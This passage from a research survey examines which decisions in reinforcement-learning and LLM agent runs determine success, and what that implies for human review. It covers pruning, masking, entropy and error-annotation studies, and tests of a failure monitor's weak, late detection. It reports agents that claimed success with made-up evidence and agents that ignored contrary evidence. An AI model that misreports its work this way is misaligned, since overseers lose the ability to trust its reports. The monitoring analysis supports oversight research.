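|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 78% | 87% |
| Krull | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Pong | 21% | 58% | 67% |
| Breakout | 10% | 46% | 46% |
| James Bond | 30% | 41% | 72% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 24% | 51% |
| Battlezone | 30% | 16% | 24% |
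| Qbert | 40% | 16% | 22% |
| Hero | 48% | 14% | 55% |
| Berzerk | 47% | 12% | 26% |
| Ice Hockey | 65% | 9% | 34% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 8% | 45% |
| Assault | 45% | 7% | 43% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 7% | 37% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 3% | 50% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Atlantis | 50% | 1% | 13% |
| River Raid | 95% | 1% | 18% |
| Star Gunner | 40% | 1% | 29% |
| Bank Heist | never reached | never reached | 38% |
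| Yars' Revenge | never reached | never reached | 35% |
| Road Runner | never reached | never reached | 23% |
| Chopper Command | never reached | never reached | 20% |
| Alien | never reached | never reached | never reached |
| Boxing | never reached | never reached | never reached |

Decisions look far more concentrated when counted by state than by step. In the 19 environments where a pruned agent reached 90% of the reward, the median agent needed its own choice in 40% of states, but the median share of steps that the default could take over was only 12%. In Demon Attack, the agent needed its own choice in only a fifth of states, yet no pruned agent with 90% of the reward used the default in more than 2% of its steps, because play rarely leaves those states. The step figures are the relevant ones for oversight because a reviewer reads steps.

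The share of states the agent needs also depends on how the researchers group them. For Breakout, Pouget and colleagues first shrank each picture to a coarse grey grid, and later used the coordinates of the ball and paddle instead. With the coordinates, the share of states the agent needed rose from 10% to 40%, while the share of steps it needed fell from 54% to 41%.

The step figures probably understate the share of an agent's choices that can be replaced with the default. A pruned agent takes the default in any state that never came up during the ranking, and in Boxing these made up 75% of the states it visited. The ranking was also poor in some games. In Phoenix, the agent needed its own choice in 97% of steps when the ranking selected the states where it kept that choice, but in 92% when they were selected at random. In Pong the ranking clearly helped, reducing the share of steps from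 78% with random selection to 42%.

Pouget and colleagues repeated the test in many of the environments with a random action as the default. They concluded that the choice of default didn't affect their findings, since the replaceable share of steps changed by ten percentage points or less in most games. But the share changed most in the environments where it had been highest, falling from 78% to 39% in CartPole, from 58% to 4% in Pong and from 46% to 5% in Breakout. Decisions in those games had seemed unimportant in large part because repeating the last action was usually right.

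Video games make that likely because successive frames are almost identical. Many game-playing agents choose an action only every fourth frame, and the game repeats it for the other three. If each frame counted as a decision, this repetition alone would make 75% of decisions prunable. Pouget and colleagues used versions of the Atari games without this built-in repetition, but an agent moving a paddle across the screen still picks the same direction many times in a row.

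### Learning which actions to randomise

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, trained a second network, the mask, to choose which decisions to replace. At each step the mask sees the state and outputs 0, which leaves the agent's action alone, or 1, which substitutes a random different action. Training adjusts the mask's parameters $\theta$ to keep the total reward as close as possible to what it was:

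$$\min_\theta \, |\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar\pi)|$$

Here $\eta(\bar\pi)$ is the original agent's expected total reward, and $\eta(\pi_\theta)$ is the masked agent's. A step is more important the more likely the mask is to leave it unchanged.

Across ten games, masking changed the reward by 5.17% on average, ranging from 0% in CartPole to 14.98% in the card game DouDizhu. A small change is informative only if the mask replaced many actions, since a mask that replaced none would leave the reward unchanged. To discourage such masks, Cheng and colleagues add a bonus for replacing actions, but they set it to zero in five of the ten games, including CartPole.

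In their attack experiment, they took the steps that the mask rated most important and made the agent act at random there. In Pong, randomising the top 10% of steps lowered the agent's winning rate by 85 percentage points, from about 91%, and extending the attack to the top 30% added only two points. When they instead attacked the 10% of steps with the highest value, the Pong agent's winning rate fell by 0.4 points. Consequence was less concentrated in Connect 4, in which players drop stones into a grid to make a line of four. There, the second tenth of the steps mattered as much as the first. Randomising the top 10% lowered the winning rate by 35 points, the top 20% by 72 and the top 30% by 86.

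In Pong, once the agent has hit the ball away, it can move as it likes until the ball comes back. In a StarCraft II game, the important steps were the opening ones, when the agent gathered resources and put up buildings. By the end, the opponent's army was gone, and the agent's units would have won without orders.

Agents may already do well at the steps where a random action would do the most damage. Cheng and colleagues retrained agents from their most important steps onward, and the win rate rose by only 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points in the four games of their main comparison. Pouget and colleagues found something similar in CartPole when they compared a good agent with one that earned less than half as much reward. The two agents chose the same action in about 80% of the top-ranked tenth of states, compared with 64% of all states, so they differed mostly in lower-ranked states.

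A follow-up paper, *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), simplified the mask's training. If random actions never do better on average than the trained agent's, masking can't raise the reward, so the mask can be trained to maximise the reward plus a bonus $\alpha$ for each action it replaces. In the same paper, agents retrained only from critical states tended to overfit to the particular situations they practised. Mixing in ordinary starting states gave better results in simulated robotics and in four applications, including driving and cyber defence.

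### Describing an agent by a few states

The most extreme numbers come from Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. They trained a network to predict how much reward an agent would earn, using the agent's actions in a small set of test situations, which the network also learned. For Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, they recorded what a near-optimal agent did in three of these situations and trained a new agent only to copy those three responses. The new agent earned a reward of 355, compared with 364 for the original. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent trained the same way on five situations earned 2,200, compared with 2,450 for the original.

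The fresh agent still acts at every step of a swim, and its network fills in sensible actions between the three examples because the right movement changes smoothly with the body's position. Swimmer never comes close to the third situation during a run, and two of Hopper's five are physically impossible, so a reviewer could not wait for those three to occur. The result shows how few examples can describe a controller, not how few decisions matter in a run, and that number varies with the body. When Faccio and colleagues trained agents through such situations directly, five were enough for a return of 2,790 in Hopper, while a two-legged walker needed at least 50 to pass 2,000.

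### Testing the states with the most at stake

None of these experiments asks what would happen if the agent did the worst thing available. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, rank states by exactly that. Write $e_{\text{opt}}(s,a)$ for the highest chance of staying safe that is still achievable after action $a$ in state $s$. The importance of the state is then the action gap between the best and the worst action:

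$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'}\,\big(e_{\text{opt}}(s,a) - e_{\text{opt}}(s,a')\big)$$

The method starts with no assumptions about the agent. It computes how safe each state would be if the agent made the best possible choices and if it made the worst. It then checks which actions the agent would choose in the highest-ranked states, holds those choices fixed and recomputes both figures. If a state is safe even when the agent makes the worst choice in every untested state, that proves the agent is safe from there. If a tested choice is dangerous, the states leading up to it move up the ranking, and the method tests them next.

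In a small maze with slippery tiles around a pool of lava, asking about states in ranked order took 33 answers to determine whether the agent was safe from each of the 196 states. It was safe from 145 and unsafe from 51. Asking in random order took almost all 196 answers. For a drone flying between buildings in simulated wind, with 25,517 states, the ranking cut the time for one check from about 30 minutes to four and a half. In the strongest wind, the method found 775 states from which the drone broke the safety rule although a safe course existed.

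Of all the methods here, this one is closest to what an overseer would want, because it shows that most decisions can go unchecked without weakening the guarantee. But it needs a complete model of the environment, with the probability of every outcome of every action, which nobody has for the web or a customer's inbox. It also needs an agent that always does the same thing in the same state. Even in a skiing game with 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues had to group similar states and test a fifth of each group, which cut the number of tests by up to four-fifths but could miss unsafe behaviour.

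### How an agent's estimate of importance changes in training

Without a model, researchers have mostly relied on the agent's own estimates of $Q$, as in the variance measure of Karino and colleagues. In a maze divided by cliffs with a single gap, the gap was the most critical state by this measure. When the agent mostly took the action with the highest estimated $Q$ in the most critical 10% of states, and explored in the rest, the median number of steps it needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450. But in their two larger tasks, labelling anything from 5% to 50% of states as critical made no significant difference, so the results don't show how many states are critical.

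The estimates can also fade during training. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues trained agents on a similar maze and tracked the variance over 2,000 rounds of play. With a standard schedule, in which the agent explores less and less during training, the variance at the gap rose and then fell, while the reward stayed high. The cliffs were still as deadly, but the agent no longer distinguished sharply between the actions that avoided them and the ones that didn't. Agents that reduced exploration only when the reward improved kept the distinction, although both kinds of agent visited the gap about 6,000 times.

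The same thing happened in a motorway simulator. Under the standard schedule, the variance in four hand-made dangerous situations rose for about 1,000 rounds, then declined while driving continued to improve. The other schedule prevented the decline in three of the four. The experiments were small, with five agents per schedule, but they point to a problem for any monitor that relies on the agent's own estimates. As an agent makes fewer mistakes, its estimates may provide less information about where a mistake would be serious.

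### Tokens at which a language model hesitates

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning, the program marks the final answer right or wrong, and common training methods then give every token in the answer the same credit or blame. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, asked whether all those tokens are worth training on. A step here is one token. They measured how uncertain the model was at each by its entropy,

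$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability that the model gives to the $j$-th possible token at position $t$. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and about 0.69 if it is tossing a coin between two tokens.

Wang and colleagues collected more than a million tokens from an open model, Qwen3-8B, as it worked on two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They measured each token's entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain what to write next. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. The uncertain tokens, which they call forking tokens, were often words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "however", "suppose" and "since". The near-certain ones tended to finish a word or a formula. Making the model choose more randomly at the forking tokens improved its answers, while doing the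 same at the other tokens could turn its output into nonsense.

Wang and colleagues then trained models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The largest, a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 63.5 on the 2024 problems and 56.7 on the 2025 ones, which was 7.7 and 11.0 points higher than with training on every token. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 11 points is a little over three problems. The 14-billion-parameter model gained about five points on each set, and the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with training on every token. Training on the other 80% of tokens made the results much worse. They also tried the top 10% and the top 50%, and neither did as well as the top 20%.

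The mathematics of training partly explains this result. Training on a token changes that token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it. A token written with 99.9% certainty therefore contributes almost nothing, and leaving out the nearly certain half of tokens removes little of the signal. The experiment shows which tokens the model can still learn from, but it doesn't measure how much the outcome depends on each one.

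A model's uncertainty about a token is an unreliable guide to whether that token affects the answer. Entropy may be high when the model chooses between "since" and "because", even though either leads to the same answer. It can also be close to zero when the model miscopies a 7 as a 1 and ruins the answer. Even if every high-entropy token did matter, a fifth of a 20,000-token answer is 4,000 tokens, too many for anyone to review one by one.

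A direct test of whether a token is pivotal would measure its value drop. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time from a certain point. If it succeeds in 95% of continuations after writing "even" and 5% after writing "odd", the choice of word largely determines whether it succeeds. If it succeeds half the time after either word, the choice doesn't affect its success rate. With 32 continuations per token, profiling one 20,000-token answer would take 640,000 continuations. Testing each sentence instead, at 20 tokens a sentence, would take 32,000.

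Wang and colleagues also tracked the positions with the highest entropy through training, and 87% of them were the same at the end as before training. These positions therefore seem much more stable than the variance estimates in the cliff maze, though entropy gives a reviewer less information about how much the outcome depends on the choice.

### Agents that use tools

The pruning results are hard to apply to an agent that edits code or sends email. Repeating the previous action is a sensible default for a paddle, but in the README run it would print the same file again. A random action would be a string of characters that isn't a valid command. A closer equivalent might be letting a weaker model choose some of the tool calls. If it could choose 80% of them without lowering the success rate, those calls would need little skill, but a malfunctioning agent might still be able to use some of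 them to do harm.

Pruning compares the agent's choice with an ordinary alternative. On the empty road in Spielberg and Azaria's example, the driver only has to carry on straight, so every step can be pruned, even though a sharp turn would be dangerous. Pranger and colleagues' ranking would put these steps near the top. A pruning experiment can therefore provide evidence that a simpler controller could handle a step, but not that the step is safe to leave unsupervised.

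The standard of success in these experiments also allowed for mistakes. An Atari agent that misses a ball usually gets another, and a pruned agent could lose 10% of the reward and still count as having recovered. Suppose an agent completes 99% of its tasks. If pruning reduces its successes by a tenth, its failures rise from one in 100 to about 11 in 100, and few businesses would consider the pruned decisions unimportant. A coding agent that can rerun its tests can also recover from some mistakes, but an agent making payments has much less opportunity to do so.

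Decisions can also matter together when none of them matters alone. Suppose an agent has two chances to back up a database before deleting the original. Skipping one backup does no harm, but skipping both loses the data. Changing one step at a time would therefore make both backups look unimportant. A mask that replaces many actions in the same run would end up keeping one backup, but the other might then look worthless. Small risks also add up. If one random action in 20 is fatal at each of 100 steps, replacing a single action with a random one is safe 95% of the time, while replacing all 100 is safe less than 1% of the time.

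The game experiments show signs of such interactions. Pouget and colleagues found that restoring one of a pruned agent's own decisions could make it do worse, because the decision led to situations where the agent still had to take the default action. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their mask may overlook two important steps whose effects on the reward cancel out. An importance score for a single step therefore holds only for a particular way of choosing actions at the other steps. If a reviewer corrects one decision, the agent may then face decisions that no one has ranked.

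## Errors that decide the outcome in the logs of LLM agents

To study agents that edit code or serve customers, researchers have mostly read the logs of failed runs and marked the mistakes. The agents make many mistakes in these runs but repair most of them. Annotators can usually name one mistake as the cause of the failure, but its position in the log depends on the task and on the instructions given to the annotators.

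### How many errors a run contains

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, asked three computer-science students to mark every mistaken step in 50 failed runs, in which agents searched the web, shopped online or did chores in a simulated household. A step counted as a local error only if all three students marked it independently and cited evidence, such as an instruction that the agent had violated. By this standard, 381 of the 1,373 steps were local errors, more than one in four and an average of 7.6 per run.

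The runs came from two public collections in which each run already had one step labelled as the critical error, meaning the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. The students traced what became of the other 331 errors. The agents repaired 205 of them (61.9%). Another 104 (31.4%) persisted, meaning a later step relied on them, and 22 (6.6%) were dormant, meaning they were neither repaired nor used. For example, one agent counted four search results as two but never used the number.

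These shares are rough because the students often disagreed about what happened to an error. Their agreement was 0.38, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qi and colleagues report that they kept a label only if all three students agreed, which is hard to reconcile with their having a label for each of the 331 errors.

More than 50 of the 381 errors (13%) may have mattered, because the collections allow exactly one critical error per run. The count would be 50 even if every run contained five fatal mistakes. Some of the 104 persistent errors, about two per run, were probably consequences of the critical error and would have disappeared with it, but others might have ruined the run by themselves.

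Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering questions. For each run they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure and any second, independent fault that also contributed. They found a second fault in 34 runs (36%), though in eight of these it was in the scaffold. Correcting only the earliest fault would probably not have saved many of the 34 runs.

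Successful runs can contain errors too. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, studied 2,790 runs by agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They divided each run into spans, which are stretches of work towards one immediate goal, such as checking a source. Errors appeared in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones. Spans with errors made up 17.4% of all spans in failed runs and 6.3% in successful runs. These figures exclude mistakes that the agent recovered from but include every span that relies on an earlier mistake, so one false belief can account for several of the spans with errors.

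Coding agents also waste steps when they succeed. In *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao et al., 2026), which counts each executed command as a step, 22% of steps were ineffective in solved runs and 40% in unsolved runs. A reviewer who stopped an agent at every mistake or wasted command would therefore interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed timeline of failure. It covers 1,184 failed and 610 successful agent runs on 89 command-line tasks. The agents combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three scaffolds. All the models date from 2025, and the agents completed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, so current agents may fail less often and in different ways. A step is one turn, with one piece of reasoning and one action.

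In each failed run, annotators marked the decisive error, which they defined as the error that, in hindsight, determined the failure, even if other errors came before it. They also marked the point of no return, after which the agent never correctly recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one.

One agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing an error, and the agent made the decisive error of assuming it had worked. By step 6, the point of no return, it had committed itself to the wrong folder. It then wrote pages there with no sign of trouble until step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository and got a message that it wasn't in one.

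Across all the failed runs, the median positions were:

| Moment | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point of no return | about 12 |
| First visible sign, in runs that had one | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median window between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step. The gap in the table is five steps because it is the difference between two medians, which need not equal the median of the differences. There was no window in 39% of failed runs. The window lasted at least three steps in 44% of them, and more than ten steps in 239 runs (about a fifth).

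A reviewer may have more time than this suggests. Zhao and colleagues placed the point of no return where they saw no further successful recovery, but they say that recovery may still have been possible. In the website run, a person looking at step 10 could have told the agent to move its files to the right folder. The one-step window therefore describes only how soon agents stop correcting themselves.

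Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently checked each failed run and settled any disagreements. They agreed closely on the timing, at 0.94 or higher, but both had started from the model's draft. Zhao and colleagues left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, which may have removed some of the longest failures.

In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption, as the agent did when it assumed that silence meant success. Another agent saw a message that the program "sudo" was missing, concluded that it lacked permission to create a shared folder, and put the folder in the wrong place. Lack of knowledge or skill caused 32.8% of decisive errors, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest.

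Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 95 runs. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it. Rewinding the agent to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it after rewinding.

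Most agents carry on after a run can no longer succeed. In the terminal runs, only 18% of failed agents stopped soon after the point of no return. Another 24% mostly tried to repair the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success and made up evidence for it, usually at or after the point of no return. An agent's own account is therefore a poor guide to whether anything went wrong.

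In 71% of successful terminal runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Successful and failed runs showed visible signs of error about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. But agents responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this difference may be due to timing, because the first sign in failed runs often came when recovery was already impossible and a response could no longer count.

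Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could spot a failure while the run was still in progress. They cut 600 runs, half of them failures, at various points to make 2,659 partial runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each partial run without knowing how it ended and judged whether it had passed the point of no return. When it judged that a run had passed that point, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18.2% of the partial runs that had passed that point when given just the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements.

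The alarms also came late. The monitor flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before the point of no return, and its median lead time was zero. Giving the monitor the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share of failures caught from 3% to 22%. For obstacles in the environment, which are easier to detect from the agent's behaviour alone, the share rose only from 38% to 42%.

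The 82% would be lower for an agent that fails less often. On early parts of successful runs, the monitor raised false alarms 2% to 3% of the time. If one partial run in 20 had passed the point of no return, and the monitor caught 28.8% of those and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the rest, about 38% of its alarms would be correct.

### Early in some tasks and late in others

Errors come early in some sets of runs and later in others. A median decisive error at step 7 of 27 might suggest that reviewers should concentrate on the start of a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues also found that the fault entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through. But in the failed web-research runs, first errors were most common at the very beginning and the very end. In TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues' collection of 486 failed runs in customer service and programming, the critical errors often fell in the middle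 or later.

| Study | What the annotators looked for | Who chose the labels | Where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The error that determined the failure | Two people, from a model's draft | Median step 7, in runs with a median of 27 |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | The earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure | A model | Median 0.18 of the run |
| Wang, Feng and colleagues | The first span with a harmful error | Experts, from two models' proposals | In failed runs, mostly at both ends |
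| Qi and colleagues | The earliest mistake responsible for the failure, excluding repaired ones | Majority of three people, who saw three models' suggestions | Often middle to late |

The tasks explain part of the difference. Customer-service agents must gather information before they can make an important decision, and programming agents explore a project before they change it. In one 49-step airline conversation, a customer with $200 to spend wanted to move both flights by a day and asked about business class. The agent made several small mistakes in the first half, such as ignoring the customer's preferred times in a search and leaving a $30 fee out of its calculations.

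At step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's rules required the same cabin throughout a booking. The system then applied business-class prices to both flights, and the payment failed. The agent blamed the payment method, tried others, and then handed the customer over to a person. The annotators chose step 25 as the critical error. The agent could hardly have made that mistake much earlier, because the customer had only just asked about a partial upgrade.

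Web-research agents can err at the start by settling on a candidate too soon, or at the end by accepting an answer without enough evidence. One agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about the players and their scores. It favoured the 2021 UK Championship final in its first span, before checking all the clues. Six spans later, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser. The contradiction is obvious there, but the error began when the agent favoured that match.

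Wang, Feng and colleagues also found errors in only 2.9% of the spans spent searching for information, compared with 60.5% of those spent choosing between candidates and 51.8% of those spent writing the final answer. For a reviewer, the kind of activity may therefore be a better guide to errors than the stage of the run. The figure for final answers is high partly because an answer that repeats an earlier false claim counts as another error.

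Li and colleagues similarly found that the errors that set off failures in coding runs were concentrated in a few of five stages of work. Environment problems and missing software came early, while misplaced edits and mistaken theories about a bug came later. With only five stages, some concentration is unavoidable, and longer stages tend to contain more errors.

Where the error falls in a run also depends on how it is defined. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared their labels with existing human labels for the same 88 runs. The two labels marked the same step in 40 runs. In 37 runs the new label came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on. In the other 11 it came later, mostly because the agents had repaired the mistake that was originally labelled and a later one caused the failure.

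The results may also depend on the annotators. Wang, Wen and colleagues used only Claude, Anthropic's model, to label the 95 runs, and had no people check a sample. For TrajErrBench, three models suggested critical steps before people chose the final ones. The final choice matched a given model's suggestion between 31% and 77% of the time, depending on the model and the task, so people did not simply copy one model. But all the annotators saw the same suggestions, which could have raised their agreement (0.91 on customer service and 0.67 on programming).

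The programming figure excludes 24 of the 110 runs that Qi and colleagues started with, because no two of the three annotators chose the same critical step in them. In some of those runs, probably no single step stood out, so leaving them out makes failures look more concentrated than they are.

An error's position as a fraction of the run also depends on how long the agent continues after making it. The terminal agents typically passed the point of no return around step 12 but continued to step 27. An error at step 7 is about a quarter of the way through a 27-step run, but it would be more than halfway through if the agent had stopped at step 12.

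Li and colleagues' tests of different step limits are also consistent with agents failing early. With GPT-5, agents solved 38.7% of tasks within ten steps and 47.1% within 40, but no more with a limit of 150 or above. With Claude Sonnet 4, the corresponding figures were 12.7%, 38.0% and 41.7%. If agents often recovered late in a run, the longer limits should have helped more. But some tasks were probably too hard for these models, since none of the five models solved any task in 65 of the 340 categories.

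### Where the decisive-step label comes from

Much of this work builds on Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 with their definition of a decisive error. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, where a step is one agent's message. The 58 runs from a hand-built system average about 52 steps, and the 126 from automatically assembled teams average about nine. One step is 11% of a nine-step run, so the labels on such short runs can't show strong concentration.

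Zhang and colleagues' experts chose the decisive steps from the logs, without re-running any of the runs. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. The three annotators of *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later collection of runs by teams of agents, also disagreed. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the agent responsible. They then discussed each case until they agreed, which gives every run one label but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

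Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 runs in the hand-built half of Who&When, the model provider's content filter ended the run by rejecting a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, an agent other than the coordinator is labeled as responsible for the failure. An earlier mistake may already have made some of these runs certain to fail, but the label alone doesn't show whether the agents could have succeeded if the filter hadn't stopped them.

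Later work has changed the definition. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) requires that the error remain unrepaired at the end of the run. If one agent gives a faulty instruction and another carries it out, the instruction is labeled as the error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also labels the step that introduced the error, but counts the later steps that the error affected as part of the failure. In the README run, opening last year's configuration file would be the decisive step, and writing the description and drawing the diagram would be failure-related.

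When correcting any one of several steps might save a run, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses fixed rules to choose the step that introduced the error over those that carried it forward. These rules make the choice consistent, but a reviewer could still have stopped the failure at any of the other steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) allows the decisive step to be the one where someone responsible for catching the error missed the last chance to do so. An agent's approval of a wrong diagram could then count as the decisive step, even though another agent drew the diagram.

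Li and colleagues instead work backwards from the failed test. They find the step that produced the error, then keep asking what earlier decision led to it until they find no earlier mistake. Two people independently labelled 15% of the runs, and their agreement was 0.73. This method shows clearly how one error led to the next, but a run can have more than one such chain.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) has annotators mark every step that contributed to the failure, including each repetition of a search that has already failed, rather than choose a single step. If an agent makes the same fruitless search six times, they mark the last five. This avoids assuming that one step decided the outcome, but five equal marks don't show whether preventing the second search would have made any difference.

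Giving agents feedback on their errors doesn't settle which step was responsible for a failure. Qi and colleagues identified a critical error in each failed run, wrote advice based on it, and let the agent try the task again. The average success rate across three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. It rose to 87.3% when they simply asked a model to find the error and write advice, so locating the error more carefully added 1.6 percentage points. They did not report results for a second attempt without advice, and some of those attempts would probably have succeeded by chance.

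The labels also concern task failure, which may have little to do with lasting harm. None of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed changed a shared or outside system, and their example of an agent renaming an account in a company's chat system comes from a different collection. Even for task failure, a label doesn't measure the value drop at the chosen step. Measuring that drop requires restarting the agent, as Shen and colleagues did with coding agents.

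## Sudden and gradual failure in coding agents

Shen and colleagues measured 47 failures of their main coding agent. In 17 of them, a single drop in the agent's chance of success accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the loss was more spread out. But these runs came from a narrow range of tasks, and most of the agent's failures were on tasks outside that range.

### Measuring the chance of success during a run

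The main agent combines a small open-source scaffold with Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and a bug counts as fixed if the agent's code passes the project's own tests. A step is one action, such as a command that searches the code, and a run can have at most 100 steps.

Shen and colleagues measured each failed run in five stages:

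1. They re-executed the agent's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the project, checking after each one that the output and the changed files matched the original run. They saved a copy of the project every five steps up to step 50, and every ten steps after that.
2. They restarted the agent eight times from each saved point, with its original history and only the steps it had left. The share of restarts that succeeded is the estimated value at that point.
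3. If two neighbouring estimates differed by at least 0.25, they restarted the agent from the midpoint and kept halving the gap, usually until they had narrowed the drop to one step.
4. They increased the number of restarts on either side of the largest drop they had found to 32.
5. They looked for the earliest step from which they could certify that the agent had almost no chance. If 24 restarts all fail, the chance is below 10% with 95% confidence, which meets their limit of 15%. One success in 24 raises the upper bound to 19%, so they could not certify that step.

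Each curve took 331 restarts on average, so the method is practical for research but not for supervising an agent as it runs. It also requires reproducible runs. Shen and colleagues rebuilt 70 of the 94 runs they tried, including some successful ones, and dropped the rest, mostly because the commands printed unpredictable values such as random tokens.

They then calculated a concentration index for each failure:

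$$C = \frac{\max_t \Delta_t^+}{\sum_t \Delta_t^+}$$

Here $\Delta_t^+$ is the value drop at step $t$, or zero if the value rose. The drops come from a fitted curve that never rises, so the drops in a failed run add up to its starting value. $C$ is therefore the share of the agent's initial chance of success lost in the largest drop. A failure is sudden (a cliff) if $C$ is at least 0.5 and gradual (erosion) otherwise.

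### How much of the loss came from one step

Shen and colleagues repeated the study with a weaker model from the same family, Qwen3.5-9B.

| | Main agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs measured | 47 | 60 |
| Sudden failures | 17 | 20 |
| Gradual failures | 30 | 40 |
| Median position of the largest drop, as a share of the run | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Median steps from the largest drop to the point of no return | 6 | 19 |
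| Restarts that ran out of steps | 31% | 58% |

For the main agent, the median index was 0.39 and the lowest was 0.20. The median run had 75 steps, so if the loss had been spread evenly, each step would have accounted for about 1.3% of it. The loss was therefore far from evenly spread, even in the gradual failures.

Some of this unevenness comes from the measurement. Each curve has about 24 measured points, so a loss spread over five unmeasured steps can look like one drop. In ten runs that Shen and colleagues used as a check, nine failures looked sudden after the first round of restarts, but only four did after the full procedure. In tests on simulated curves, though, the full procedure mistook only 1% of gradual failures for sudden ones, while it mistook 21% of one kind of sudden failure for gradual ones.

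The split also depends on the threshold. Four of the 17 sudden failures had an index that rounds to 0.50. A threshold of 0.6 would give 11 sudden failures, and a threshold of 0.4 would give 23. A sudden failure can also be a small loss. In four of the 17, the agent's estimated chance of success started at 12% or less.

In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, so a reviewer who looked only at edits would usually start after it had happened. The step with the largest drop was an edit in only 6% of runs. It was a read, such as opening or searching a file, in 81% of runs, but reads made up 75% of all steps. That difference amounts to about three of the 47 runs, so these steps were only slightly more likely than others to be reads.

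The exact position of the largest drop is uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating the whole measurement on each curve, the repeat found the same step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Sudden failures were easier to locate, but the repeat still found the same step only 39% of the time. This uncertainty also affects the figures for where decisive steps occur and what they are.

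The fitted curve can also miss a recovery. In one run on Django, a web framework, two of eight restarts succeeded from step 60 and all eight from step 70, but by step 93 the agent had almost no chance of success. The curve starts at 0.40 and never rises, so it misses most of the drop after step 70. Shen and colleagues found only two clear recoveries like this among the 47 runs, though many smaller ones would be impossible to distinguish from noise.

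Agents restarted later also have fewer steps left, so some of the loss comes from running out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave restarts the full 100 steps in ten runs, the largest drop moved later in four and stayed within three steps of its original position in the other six. For the second agent, it moved later in all ten. If we leave out the 18 runs in which the main agent hit the step limit, 12 of the remaining 29 failures were sudden, a slightly higher share than in the full set.

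In nine of the second agent's 20 sudden failures, the largest drop in its chance of success came at the last step, when it submitted its work. The main agent had no sudden failures of this kind. Just before submitting, the second agent still had a roughly 40% to 90% chance of succeeding if it continued from there. A reviewer would at least know when to look for these failures, since submission is easy to recognise.

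### One sudden failure

One of the clearest sudden failures occurred when the agent tried to fix a broken spacing setting for groups of charts in Matplotlib, a charting library. It had fixed this bug in two of its eight original runs. In one failed run, it reproduced the bug and, at step 5, read the code for SubFigure, the component that contained it. Nine of 32 restarts from that point succeeded.

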